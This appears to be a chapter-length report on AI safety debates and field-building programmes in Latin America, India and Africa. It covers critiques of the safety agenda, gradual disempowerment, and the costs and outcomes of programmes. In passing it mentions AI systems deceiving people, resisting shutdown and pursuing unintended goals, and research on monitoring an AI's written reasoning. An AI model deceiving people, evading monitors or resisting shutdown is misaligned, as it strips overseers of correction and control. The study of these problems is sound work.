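Some critics think the hubs' agenda is wrong everywhere. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Gebru and Torres, 2024) traces the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) to twentieth-century eugenics in Britain and the United States. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including effective altruism. Gebru and Torres argue that people building AGI use the language of "safety" to evade accountability, while their systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because they think these can be made safe.

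Even if this history is accurate, it can't show how likely a catastrophe is, since people with bad motives may still be right about a danger. It is more relevant to whom to trust, which matters to a government choosing its advisers.

A related and more common claim is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is doing now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) splits this claim into two steps. Talk of extinction must cause something, such as more hype and investment, and that must then draw effort away from present harms. Either step could be false. For example, ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry about extinction. Technology executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could distract people from present harms, but talk of extinction may not be what made those executives prominent.

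*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim on individuals. In three experiments with 10,800 people in total, some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

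Concern about immediate harms did not consistently drop, and people rated these harms as more likely than catastrophe throughout. In the one result that supported the critics, people in the second experiment who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

All the participants lived in the United States or Britain, and none was deciding how to spend a ministry's budget. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments are evidence against a simple effect on individuals but do not show what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

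Fear of extinction from AI suddenly became prominent in 2023, and the evidence on whether it displaced institutions' attention to other harms that year is mixed. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. President Biden's executive order in October covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. A small ministry in an LMIC might face a harsher trade-off, because if it has two officials who understand AI, work on one subject may well displace work on another.

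Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, distinguishes "model risks", which come from what a system can do, from "deployment risks", which arise when a particular institution uses a system on particular people. Liz Orembo, who works at Research ICT Africa and serves on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy, accepts that worries about frontier models deceiving people or helping with biological attacks are legitimate. But many harms in Africa are deployment risks, which a model can cause even if it passes every frontier safety test. Examples are a credit score that shuts out informal workers and a welfare system with no way to appeal. A UN scientific panel has also reported machine translations of "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

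Orembo's argument also fits Cartwright's account of support factors. A company's transparency report is useful where courts, regulators and journalists can act on it, but may change very little where they can't. Orembo proposes a safety institute run through the African Union, since few of the continent's 54 countries could staff one alone.

Most of these arguments support adding to the agenda, and someone could accept them and still think loss of control is the greater danger. But the priorities still conflict when the institute has to decide what to test first.

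Part of the disagreement is about what words mean. Tattle, an Indian organisation that works on digital safety, identifies three strands of AI safety: engineering systems to follow human values, testing them for social harms, and preparing for catastrophe. Tattle wants lists of risks that start from local languages, history and culture. Orembo calls some everyday harms "existential" because they damage people slowly. In the hubs, the word usually means a threat to humanity's survival or future, so people can agree about the harms and still seem to disagree about which are existential.

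### Reasons of their own

LMICs may also have their own reasons to worry about advanced AI. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) give six in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. They use "highly capable AI" to mean systems that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people and pursue long-term goals with little supervision. They exclude China from the "Global South".

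Their first reason is economic. Many poorer countries have relied on cheap labour, in factories and in services such as telemarketing. If AI undercuts that labour, foreign companies can move the work back home. The second is war, because armed groups could buy or smuggle more capable autonomous weapons. Third, governments could spy on and censor people more cheaply where courts are weak. Fourth, people in several of these countries trust AI more than people in rich countries do, which could make them easier to manipulate. Fifth, systems trained mostly on Western data could push other cultures further aside. Finally, an AI with goals its makers didn't intend could kill people on a vast scale.

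Only the last of these is the loss of control that worries the hubs most, so a reader who finds extinction far-fetched can still accept most of the paper. Some of its arguments are better supported than others. The economic argument draws on a known pattern of trade, but the suggestion that lower levels of education leave people more open to manipulation by AI relies on studies of misinformation, whose findings may not apply to AI.

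A country may have good reason to care about AI safety but little power to act on it. Abungu and colleagues expect domestic rules to have limited use, because people can reach foreign models through a virtual private network and the data centres may be abroad. They want governments to appoint expert groups on highly capable AI, form coalitions, and press AI companies and Western states while the systems are still in development. But a country that can't enforce rules on a foreign company also has little to bargain with. According to *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), the Global South lacks the leverage of the European Union, which has itself struggled with AI built elsewhere. The proposal from Abungu and colleagues therefore depends on coalitions, and they don't show that these would be strong enough.

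An organiser in Ibadan, Nigeria, argues that weak oversight can itself lead to catastrophe. AI is reaching African countries before they have regulators who can supervise it. Some governments already use it for surveillance, and disinformation spreads where people have few ways to check it. Human control could then weaken gradually, without any single dramatic failure. On this view, teaching Nigerian officials about oversight is AI safety work, and people are wrong to classify it as "AI for good".

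This is plausible for Nigeria itself. In a country of more than 200 million people, a failure of oversight could easily do catastrophic harm. It is less clear that it would endanger the rest of the world, because the damage would have to spread, for example through criminals using a badly supervised system to attack people abroad. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the general case that present harms can make other existential risks worse, but it leaves estimates of how likely this is to later research.

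### Gradual disempowerment and dependency

A Brazilian researcher who mapped AI safety work in Latin America in 2026 thinks the two camps can find common ground in the idea that people could lose control over their future without any AI seizing power, which *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes.

The argument starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people as taxpayers, soldiers and workers. If AI can fill these roles better and more cheaply, people lose some of the influence that comes from being needed, and their votes and buying choices become easier to ignore.

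Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a rentier state, a country whose government relies on income from a resource such as oil. Such a government depends less on taxing its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. A state that relied on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way.

Problems in one system can also spread to another, as when rich companies use their profits to shape the law. At first, people might lose only relative influence, still growing richer while controlling a smaller share of everything. In the worst case, their influence would shrink in absolute terms until they couldn't secure what they need to live.

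The Brazilian researcher sees this as the same process that Latin Americans have long called dependency. In the decades after the Second World War, economists in the region argued that countries that export raw materials and import technology stay subordinate to the countries that make the technology, so decisions about their economies are made elsewhere. AI fits this pattern because many poorer countries now import systems that foreign companies designed for other places. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) calls this systemic technological dependency.

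In both dependency and gradual disempowerment, people lose power because others no longer need their consent. But dependency is about some people dominating others, whereas gradual disempowerment could leave almost everyone without control, including people in rich countries. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026) points to another difference. Colonial economies exploited poor countries because they needed the labour, but an economy run by AI might bypass those countries. Informal workers could lose access to credit and insurance because automated systems can't verify their records, well before they lose their jobs to robots. Well-connected people in the same countries might do fine.

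The remedies also differ. A country that builds its own AI depends less on foreign companies, but if that AI also frees the government from needing its citizens' work and taxes, it makes gradual disempowerment worse. An American law that kept people in charge of important decisions in the United States might do nothing for Kenya. The concept of gradual disempowerment gives the two camps a useful shared description of a danger, but they could still want opposite policies.

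Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out people who notice, organise and fight back. This seems a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast. But resistance may be harder where unions, courts and newspapers are weak, so the objection is less reassuring in some LMICs than in, say, France.

### Fit in, build in parallel or reshape

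The Brazilian researcher sorts what Latin Americans are doing into three approaches. The first is to fit in, by joining the hubs' companies, fellowships and think tanks. The second is to build in parallel, with the region's own models and computing power. The third is to reshape, by adapting the hubs' methods and using the results to change the global agenda.

The researcher prefers the third and calls it *antropofagia*, or cultural cannibalism. Brazilian modernists of the 1920s, including the poet Oswald de Andrade, used the word to describe how an artist could devour foreign culture and make something new from it, instead of copying or rejecting it.

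Fitting in makes most sense if the Chilean assessment is right that the best opportunities are abroad. It does little for institutions at home unless people return or help from a distance.

Building in parallel is expensive. AI companies now sell "sovereign" clouds and models, but *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) relays a warning that these can conceal continued dependence on the United States. Owning a model also doesn't make it safe. The Brazilian researcher found no systematic safety evaluations for LatamGPT, an open model that a Chilean centre coordinates.

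One example of reshaping is to attack a model to find its weaknesses, but in Portuguese and with local minorities in mind. Local researchers should be good at this, and their findings may help developers everywhere. The group from India, Malaysia and Colombia gives similar advice, which is to pick a global problem and then look for a local advantage. However, researchers in Brazil who find a flaw in an American model can't make the company fix it. The researcher concedes that Latin American countries are consumers of AI with little say over how companies release it.

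A person can also take different approaches at different times, perhaps by spending five years in London and then starting a laboratory in São Paulo. A government or funder with one budget faces a harder choice.

### Disagreements that facts could settle, and others

One way to sort these disputes is to imagine that both sides had all the same facts, and ask whether they would still disagree.

Much of the disagreement about careers would probably be resolved by knowing what share of applicants from each country get jobs in a hub, how many later help people at home, and what similar people achieve who never leave. Researchers could also test whether attention to catastrophic risk displaces other work by comparing how a ministry's staff spent their time before and after it took up the subject. Nobody in these debates offers such figures for an LMIC.

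Other disagreements would remain. People often ask the group behind the career guide why they should care about suffering abroad when there is so much around them. One answer is that everyone's suffering counts equally, but that is a moral principle. Someone who feels a special duty to her neighbours, or who wants to stay near her parents, hasn't made a factual mistake. People can also agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to prevent harm that is certain to affect a million people or a small chance of harm to everyone.

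The question of who should define "safety" is partly factual, because outsiders miss failures in languages they don't speak. It is also about who has the right to decide, which better data wouldn't settle.

The hardest disagreement is a factual one about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and no one can settle it yet. Someone who puts the chance at 10% will set different priorities from someone who puts it at 0.1%, even if they share the same values. Readers can't learn which figure is closer from the essays from Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil, or from the hubs' own guides. It is much easier to find out where the graduates of a course end up, and organisers in Latin America, India and Africa have begun to report this.

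## Reports from programmes in Latin America

Organisers in Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Argentina have tried field-building in their own countries and written about how it went. Their reports are good evidence of what the programmes cost, what went wrong and where participants got stuck, but weak evidence of the programmes' effects, because they don't compare participants with similar students who didn't take part. The organisers are also judging their own work, sometimes while asking for money to continue it.

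### What Condor Camp measured

Condor Camp gave talented Brazilian university students about a week of classes on AI safety, hoping that some would pursue careers in the field. The third camp, held in Mexico City in February 2024, had 17 places for Brazilians. Seven went to students from one applied mathematics school in Rio de Janeiro, according to FGV's *Condor Camp*, a news item from the school's parent institution. The students attended lectures on AI policy and technical AI safety, went to career panels, and planned projects to finish at home. Two people from earlier camps returned to help.

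Condor Camp surveyed the third group after six months and the second group after twelve, and 70% replied. It reported that 4% of participants held AI safety positions, 23% had taken part in safety research, 25% were building communities and 32% had shifted towards careers in the field.

These percentages are based on few people. If all three camps were about the same size, 4% of everyone who attended is two people. Condor Camp's two examples are a research assistant at GovAI, a governance institute in Britain, and a fellow on SPAR, a part-time research programme. The people who answered the survey may also have been keener than those who didn't. If the 32% comes from the survey and none of the people who didn't answer had changed course, the true share is about 22%.

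Condor Camp also asked the third group how likely they would have been to achieve similar things without the camp, and 82%, which would be 14 of the 17, answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". These answers are guesses, and participants who enjoyed their week abroad may have overstated the camp's effect. The selection process was probably a better safeguard, because Condor Camp tried to pick students who were new to AI safety and so had more to gain than those already on their way there. But it also recruited from top universities, whose best students might have found the field anyway.

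In November 2024 Condor Camp took the format to South Africa, spending $61,004 on 24 participants, about $2,540 each. At the start, 15 of them saw a lack of knowledge as a barrier to working in AI safety, and by the end only 8 did. The number worried about funding rose from 5 to 10, perhaps because they now had a better idea of what such a career involves. A third of the participants applied for entry-level positions and all of these passed the first screening, but only two got any further.

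### Advice that went out of date within a year

Renan Araujo, a Brazilian lawyer who co-founded Condor Camp, reviewed a year of this work in a June 2023 essay. He also drew on conversations with dozens of people running similar projects in other LMICs, his term for developing countries with practically no AI safety field. He argues that the right way to build a field there changed twice that year.

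Until November 2022, in what Araujo calls the growth phase, money for experiments was fairly easy to get and not much could go wrong. Few people in Brazil had an opinion on advanced AI, and even a failed project taught the field something about a new country. It was reasonable then for bright generalists without deep knowledge of AI to start projects. The main difficulty was presentation, because organisers usually introduced AI through longtermism, the view that protecting future generations is a moral priority, which sounded remote compared with poverty. Araujo thought it better to say that a catastrophe would also set back schools, hospitals and economic growth, as COVID had.

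The crisis phase began with the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor. Other funders slowed down too, and scandals over racism and sexual harassment further damaged effective altruism's reputation. In Brazil, India and Mexico, professors and other experts warned students that AI safety was unscientific and resembled a doomsday cult. Araujo wrote memos arguing that field-building abroad should slow down, because people new to the subject might learn of it only through the scandals.

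The mainstream phase began in March 2023, when an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems helped make the dangers of AI a normal topic. Recruiting became much easier, and Brazil's national news even covered the risk of extinction. Araujo still wanted high standards, but now because officials were hearing from many groups with opinions about AI and could easily turn to someone else after one amateurish meeting.

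He also worried about how governments would respond. Brazilian presidents of both left and right have treated environmental protection as a luxury for developed countries. A ministry that hears how powerful AI may become could likewise conclude that it needs to catch up, and an organiser who wanted caution would then have helped speed up development.

His advice for the mainstream phase was to do things in this order:

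1. Start with a modest educational project, such as training a small group of colleagues, and don't advertise it widely.
2. Ask experienced people for criticism before putting a lot of time into it.
3. Approach important decision-makers only after building a track record and getting good feedback.

He thought that people who began with a policy think tank were in most cases making a mistake.

People in the hubs often show each other rough plans and expect objections. Araujo suspects that many people in LMICs aren't used to this, so they overestimate its risks and underestimate its benefits. An organiser who advises people in Recife to ask for early criticism may first have to convince them that a bad draft won't count against them.

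Young people in LMICs are also more likely than those in richer countries to help pay household bills, and many feel that they will get only a few chances at a career. When grants stopped in late 2022, some organisers found other work, and some of them did not return when funding resumed. A delay of a few months could end a project in Brazil, while someone in London with savings might be able to wait it out.

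Araujo is fairly confident about this history but less so about his recommendations. He allows that it might be better to move fast while people are paying attention, before others set the terms of the debate. Waiting to talk to policymakers is also risky because the legislature may finish its AI law in the meantime. He had met people from LMICs who accepted the arguments for AI safety, emigrated for fellowships and ended up doing capabilities research. One commenter replied that it was too late to worry much about speeding up AI by accident. Araujo agreed that the concern had become smaller but did not drop it.

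None of the turning points in this history happened in Latin America, but a Brazilian programme that relied on the hubs for money and ideas was also affected by their bankruptcies and scandals. The advice to let keen beginners try things was fairly sound in October 2022 but, on Araujo's account, poor two months later, even though the cities and students were the same. In Nancy Cartwright's terms, the advice had lost some of its support factors, the other conditions it needed in order to work.

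### Two events for beginners

The AI Safety Group at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile (UC Chile) held a four-day "Thinkathon" at the end of February 2023, in the middle of Araujo's crisis phase. The organisers were surprised by how easily they could discuss AI safety with everyone. Of the 26 people who answered a survey afterwards, 76% had never heard of the subject before. This may explain the organisers' experience, since the scandals were unlikely to put off students who didn't know the field existed.

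Forty students came in person and ten joined online. The organisers avoided the word "hackathon" to attract people who didn't program, and provided plenty of introductory material. Around 54% of participants were about to start university, and some came from economics and other fields. Only 20% were women or non-binary, and the organisers admitted they had no good ideas for changing this.

Teams at the event could choose from six problems, two of which came from an international prize competition, the AI Alignment Awards. One was the shutdown problem, which is how to build a capable system that lets people switch it off. The other was goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but leads it to do the wrong thing elsewhere. About 77% of the teams started on one of these two, regardless of experience, and soon got stuck. The organisers concluded that they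 should have been clearer about how hard the problems were and should have told beginners to aim for a small step forward instead of a solution.

Even so, the teams submitted 13 proposals, far more than the organisers expected. Nine were about the two competition problems, and one of those nine took second place. The first- and third-place teams both studied honesty in language models by running experiments on OpenAI's systems. Beginners could at least get results on honesty in a few days.

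The group knew few people in Chile with experience in AI safety, so mentors abroad joined by video or chat. Participants rated the mentors' help 4.4 out of 5. Other student organisations publicised the event, helped with logistics and paid for most of the prizes. Food cost about $20 a person and prizes about $15. The university turned out to be unable to host the event because of its academic calendar, so the organisers had to find two free venues within a couple of days.

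The group was less good at keeping people involved. It had planned to recruit for a longer course through the event, but it opened applications late and was slow to contact those who were interested. Participants who answered the survey reported a clear rise in interest in AI safety, but they were only asked after the event how interested they had been before it, and about half of the participants didn't respond.

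In December 2023 a study group at the University of São Paulo held a similar event in Ribeirão Preto, in the state's interior. ALAI-USP's *Unlocking Careers in AI Safety through Event Methodology* records 52 registrations, 30 participants and three submissions, but does not report that anyone went on to a career in AI safety. The founder of a large Brazilian hackathon company volunteered to help run the event. The organisers argue that short events with cash prizes attract students and keep them to the end, but more than 20 registrants apparently never took part. The organisers also hoped to spread effective altruism, and 12 people expressed interest in joining.

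### Two closures and a growing hub

Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship at ITAM, a university in Mexico City, had both closed by 2026, according to the Brazilian researcher who mapped the region's AI safety work that year. The fellowship's organisers had in effect planned a small, temporary hub in Mexico. *Announcing the ITAM AI Futures Fellowship* (AmAristizabal and Fernandez, 2023) describes an eight-week programme in January and February 2024, when many AI researchers would be visiting the city. It was open to students and early-career people from any country. Each fellow would do a project with a mentor, who could be remote and would receive $1,000 for about an hour a week.

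The organisers of the two programmes don't appear to have published their reasons for closing. Condor Camp got a grant of $652,465 in the year of its third camp, according to Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp Summer Program for Brazilian Students 2024* (2024), so a lack of money may not be why it closed. Keeping staff may have been harder than finding money. One team member left before the South African camp to pursue other projects, and local partners took over more of the logistics. Araujo remained an adviser but was working at IAPS, the policy institute. People who can run such a programme can often get other jobs in the field, so perhaps the organisers were hard to replace.

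Organisations outside Latin America have closed too. Arkose, a field-building organisation, held individual calls with 311 professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. It reported that 78% of them said the first call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. Arkose applied to every major funder of such work, got little or no feedback, and closed for lack of money.

The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) is probably the largest AI safety community in Latin America. Eitan Sprejer and Luca De Leo founded it in 2024 around the University of Buenos Aires. According to one early organiser, a sympathetic faculty member emailed students for the group and came to most of the sessions, while handing out flyers in AI classes worked only moderately well. The group said little about catastrophe at first and introduced it through the readings. One regular attendee, a physics professor, had come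 to learn about reducing bias in her research.

The course now lasts 13 weeks, with two and a half hours in person on Friday afternoons and about as much reading at home. BAISH asks applicants for good English, so the course selects people who already have one of the main skills they need to work with the hubs. It presumably also loses some students who work on Fridays.

Sprejer at one point counted more than 150 members, and BAISH's *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow* gives a figure of over 250 by mid-2026. This is the size of a WhatsApp group, which people can join without taking part in anything else. More than 80 people have taken BAISH's courses, and its monthly social events draw 50 to 80 people, about half of them for the first time. At that rate, a year of events would bring in 300 to 480 newcomers, more than the whole WhatsApp group, so many people probably come once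 and don't return.

Students who want to do research can apply to a sister programme, AI Safety Argentina (AISAR). According to BAISH's *Our Programs*, it pays $600 a month for six months of work at 20 hours a week, plus a computing budget. Over a full year, that rate would come to about half of Argentina's average income per person, for roughly half a working week. The stipend addresses the problem Araujo described, of students who can't afford to experiment. AISAR took six scholars in the second half of 2025 and planned to take 15 the next time.

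AISAR came partly out of the hubs' own training. A $77,000 grant paid for its start, and Good Ventures' *AI Safety Argentina* (2025) names Iván Arcuschin and Agustín Martinez Suñé as its organisers. Arcuschin has a doctorate from the University of Buenos Aires and took part in MATS. Martinez Suñé spent the summer of 2024 in London on a PIBBSS research fellowship, and PIBBSS describes the Argentine scholarship as a direct result of it. A reader of the LMIC career guide had noticed the same pattern of people going abroad for direct work and then helping at home. They can also bring in contacts cheaply. Martinez Suñé's *Seminario AISAR* (2025), a message to the science faculty's mailing list, said that a specialist at a British research agency was due to give AISAR's seminar by video in November 2025.

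### How far Buenos Aires has got

BAISH lists seven pieces of research from 2025: three hackathon reports, two preprints, a paper for a workshop at NeurIPS (a leading machine learning conference) and a master's thesis. One of the hackathon reports won first place for finding four ways around a proposed ban on developing superintelligent AI. One of the preprints studies how well people can monitor an AI system by reading its written reasoning. This is mainstream AI safety research, produced in a region without a university laboratory for it. But Sprejer or De Leo is an author of six of the seven pieces, and both had outside support. According to BAISH's *Our Team*, De Leo had received grants to retrain, and Sprejer had an Apart Research fellowship as well as his AISAR scholarship. The list is therefore better evidence of what two able founders can achieve than of how much the courses help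 an average student.

The hub also says it was instrumental in placing at least five members, including directors, in full-time AI safety jobs at employers including 80,000 Hours and Apart Research. It helped about 20 others get onto outside fellowships and training programmes, most often ML4Good, a short bootcamp. These are good results for a volunteer group in its third year, but they don't show how many of these people would have applied anyway, and most of the places are with organisations based abroad. The Brazilian researcher found that the region's programmes still mostly send people abroad.

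BAISH depends on 16 volunteers with limited time. Its grants up to mid-2026 covered daily expenses but not salaries, so its directors donated the money for a part-time operations manager and some community managers. It asked donors for $27,000 to fund one and a half senior posts for six months, at a full-time rate of $3,000 a month. It thought the most likely cause of failure was not finding the right people. *Running the Bogota Hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*, by an organiser in Colombia who hopes to build something similar, identifies organisers' time as the limit, ahead of talent or money.

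With a larger budget, the hub would also hire someone to lead a think tank that advises Argentine politicians. It has spent two years on courses and research before any policy work, which matches the order Araujo suggests.

### Why one programme grew and two closed

The three programmes differed in many ways at once.

| | Condor Camp | AI Futures Fellowship | Buenos Aires hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | About a week away from home | Eight weeks in Mexico City | Weekly classes, monthly events, six-month scholarships |
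| Participants | Brazilian students, later South Africans | Early-career people from any country | Mainly people in Buenos Aires |
| Outside experts | Visiting speakers | Visiting or remote mentors | Remote speakers and co-authors |
| By mid-2026 | Closed | Closed | Growing |

One plausible explanation is that the hub's members live in the same city and see each other every week. Someone who loses interest can come back a couple of months later, and a good participant can teach the following year. After a camp, by contrast, the students go home to different universities, and the organisers have to start again with a new group. Condor Camp knew about this problem, so in South Africa it set aside money for participants' projects and arranged for a group in Cape Town to keep in touch with them.

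Other explanations fit just as well. The hub is cheaper to run, and its volunteers can carry on for a while without a grant. It had an ally on the faculty early on. Greater Buenos Aires has around 16 million people and a sizeable technology industry. The hub also started in 2024, after the crisis that froze many earlier projects.

Three cases are too few to show which of these mattered. Suppose 12 traits have no effect on survival and each is found in half of all programmes. The chance that Buenos Aires has a particular trait and both closed programmes lack it is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in eight. On average, Buenos Aires would have one or two of the 12 traits that both closed programmes lack, purely by chance.

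It is also early to say that the hub has lasted, since it is two years old, about the age Condor Camp had reached when it went to South Africa. A fair comparison would follow every programme that started in the region, including small ones that closed and left no written record.

A programme can also leave something useful behind after it closes. Two Condor Camp students wrote a handbook on how to study the inner workings of neural networks and got a class on it started at their institution in Rio. Participants in the South African camp founded AI safety groups at the universities of the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch. AI Safety México ran events in Mérida and Guadalajara in 2026, after the fellowship in Mexico City had ended, though the fellowship may have had no influence on the group.

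## Reports from programmes in India and Africa

Organisers in India and Africa describe many of the same difficulties as those in Latin America, especially shortages of money and mentors. The fullest Indian account is a list of lessons from conversations, and most of the African figures come from announcements and funding requests. Like the Latin American reports, these sources are better evidence of what programmes cost and teach than of how well they work.

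### Why people drop out in India

A small team in India has written up what it learned from more than 300 one-to-one conversations, full-time community building from February 2022 to January 2023, and two conferences, in 2023 and 2025. Most of the people it talked to were between 18 and 35. The team was building a community around effective altruism as a whole, so only some of these people were interested in AI safety. The team presents its lessons as personal observations and says some may be wrong.

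In the team's experience, people often leave while they still care about the work, because months go by without visible progress or outside recognition. In India, they have few peers doing similar work and few organisations to compare themselves with, while their friends in conventional jobs are getting promoted. Many people in this age group also expect to support their parents in retirement or help younger siblings, so each extra year without a proper salary costs them more.

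The team's remedy is for someone senior to trust a newcomer early. Many people in India benefit from a first serious opportunity, such as a well-organised volunteer role, under someone credible. They can begin with small projects that give quick results and move on to slower ones as their confidence grows.

The team also found great demand for mentorship, career guidance and long-term roles, more than for single events. *Field Notes from India #1* criticises the new retreats and round tables that have been proposed every week since the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026, almost always without an explanation of how the work would continue afterwards. But events are clearly useful for finding co-founders. The team estimates that an organiser has to talk to about 150 people before finding good matches, and events are the fastest way to meet that many.

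The team says even modest success takes at least two years, so anyone trying an unconventional career should have enough money to last that long. Taken literally, this advice would rule out many of the people the team is worried about, unless a funder supports them during that time. The team also wants recruiters to be honest about how uncertain the career is. Some people will drop out when they hear this, but those who find out halfway through may stop trusting the movement.

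Surveys worked badly. Each took five to ten reminders, and the few people who answered gave little detail. The team now recommends posting a quick poll and arranging conversations with those who respond. This is probably better for understanding people's reasons but worse for measuring results, because people who have lost interest are unlikely to answer the poll. Some people may also never get a conversation. In *Insights from a community builder in India*, another organiser describes writing to someone involved in the movement there and getting no reply.

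The team thinks family pressure may be just as common in other cultures, and Araujo's account of Brazil suggests that it is. The team offers some other advice to community builders everywhere, such as not taking sides in members' disputes. It is less sure whether organisers elsewhere need about 150 conversations to find co-founders, and asks them to compare their experiences. It describes the need for a credible sponsor, the demand for mentorship and the lack of research training as features of India, but does not claim they are unique to India.

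### Building on a surplus

The team suggests that organisers build on whatever their region has in surplus. The United States has a lot of capital, so it makes sense that it has many grant-making organisations. India has what the team calls a "perceived surplus" of technical talent, so organisers there could concentrate on drawing engineers into the field. However, a country can have many good programmers but few people who know how to design an experiment, and the team also says that Indians miss real opportunities because they lack research training.

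Three groups can also end up waiting for one another. Funders want to see people they find exciting doing work that matters. Those people want jobs that use their skills and pay reasonably within a year or two. Organisations could offer such jobs, but they need funding first.

Shortages also change how people treat each other. Where funders are few, people protect their contacts. Where good staff are few, organisations try to poach them from one another, and where jobs are few, people keep quiet about openings. The team thinks organisers should let people act independently but keep information in one shared place. These shortages are a plausible reason why American funders and Indian talent don't easily find each other. If that is right, paying for a few first jobs might achieve more than running another course.

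### A research programme in Kenya

The ILINA Program selects students and recent graduates from across Africa and trains them to do research. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, studied law in Nairobi and at Harvard and is now a doctoral student at Cambridge, according to LawAI's page *Cecil Abungu*. He was also lead author on the paper about why poorer countries should care about highly capable AI. Open Philanthropy recommended a $294,000 grant to him for a fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism in English-speaking Africa, and this grant appears to have paid for the programme's early years.

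The ILINA Program (2024) offered a 12-week seminar, in Nairobi or online, covering AI, pandemics and animal welfare. Recent graduates could also become fellows. They attended the seminar and then spent about three months on a research project with a mentor, working at least 20 hours a week, for $3,500.

ILINA Program's *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus* covers a narrower subject than before, the governance of catastrophic risks from AI, and includes a short introduction to social science research. For the next round, *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* invited projects in seven areas, including how African policymakers could govern AI in line with the aims of AI safety. ILINA's researchers have also proposed ways to test AI models for risks in African settings.

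ILINA has also raised its pay. In *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, a request on Manifund, where donors fund small projects, it sought stipends of $12,000 per fellow to match what similar fellowships pay elsewhere. This is more than five times Kenya's average annual income per person. A graduate who could earn well in law or software may need an offer of that size, and the Indian team's account of why people leave supports paying properly. But $12,000 would have covered three fellows at the 2024 rate. One commenter endorsed the request as a bet on Abungu, whose earlier work they knew. An equally able organiser without such contacts might find it harder to raise the money.

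By 2024 ILINA's former participants had gone on to the GovAI research fellowship, the AI Futures Fellowship and a training programme in animal advocacy. ILINA doesn't say how many people went to each, so the list doesn't show its success rate. Some of its people also work for African institutions. Gathoni Ireri, for example, is both a junior research scholar at ILINA and a research assistant at the University of Cape Town's AI Initiative, according to Tech Policy Press' *Gathoni Ireri*.

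### Two approaches in Cape Town

The University of Cape Town (UCT) has had an effective altruism student society since 2018. It now takes part in two AI safety projects with quite different priorities.

The University of Cape Town (UCT) and the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security in September 2025. Two development funders, the British foreign ministry and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), finance the hub. IDRC calls it the first of its African AI laboratories devoted to policy and governance. At the launch, Jonathan Shock, who leads the hub with Rachel Adams, said that existential risks are important but that election disinformation, surveillance and effects on jobs in Africa had received far less attention (Julius, 2025, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*).

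According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *GCG Annual Report* (2026), one of the hub's projects works with community organisations to record the harms that AI does to women and girls. The hub has also planned activities that would be familiar in London, such as hackathons, fellowships and workshops on attacking models to find their weaknesses. UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists research opportunities for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student. Because the hub works through a university, a student who can't find a job in AI safety will still have a degree that other employers recognise, so the risk that the Indian team describes should be smaller.

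The UCT AI Initiative says the hub's targets are at least six publications, training for more than 20 researchers from at least seven countries, and "tangible influence" on policy in two or more African countries. Publications are easy to count, but the hub's influence on policy could be hard to prove. Most of its first-year achievements are things it has started. The Global Center's free online course on responsible AI was planned for 200 people and enrolled more than 1,000. This shows that many people wanted to take the course, but it is little evidence of what they learned.

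A separate organisation, AI Safety South Africa, ran the other project, a three-month fellowship in cooperative AI. This field studies how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people, and how they can help people cooperate. The organisation borrowed its method from PIBBSS, the research fellowship that also helped train an organiser of the Argentine scholarship. UCT's AI Initiative was a partner, and mentors came from institutions including Google DeepMind and MIT.

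The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that the fellowship accepted about one in 100 applicants and that ten fellows finished in April 2026. They came from eight countries, of which only South Africa and Sudan are African. People chosen this selectively, like Condor Camp's recruits from top universities, might have done well anyway.

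Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* gives a budget of about $20,500 per fellow, 46% of it for the stipend. The organisers wanted Cape Town to be a cheaper alternative to the British and American hubs, and an option for researchers who have trouble getting visas there. This is a clever way around one of the main requirements of the standard advice, getting to such a hub, but it helps only people who can enter South Africa. The programme still selects and connects people much as a London fellowship does. The organisers hoped for 12 to 15 fellows because a smaller group would have a weaker network, but at one point they had money for only six.

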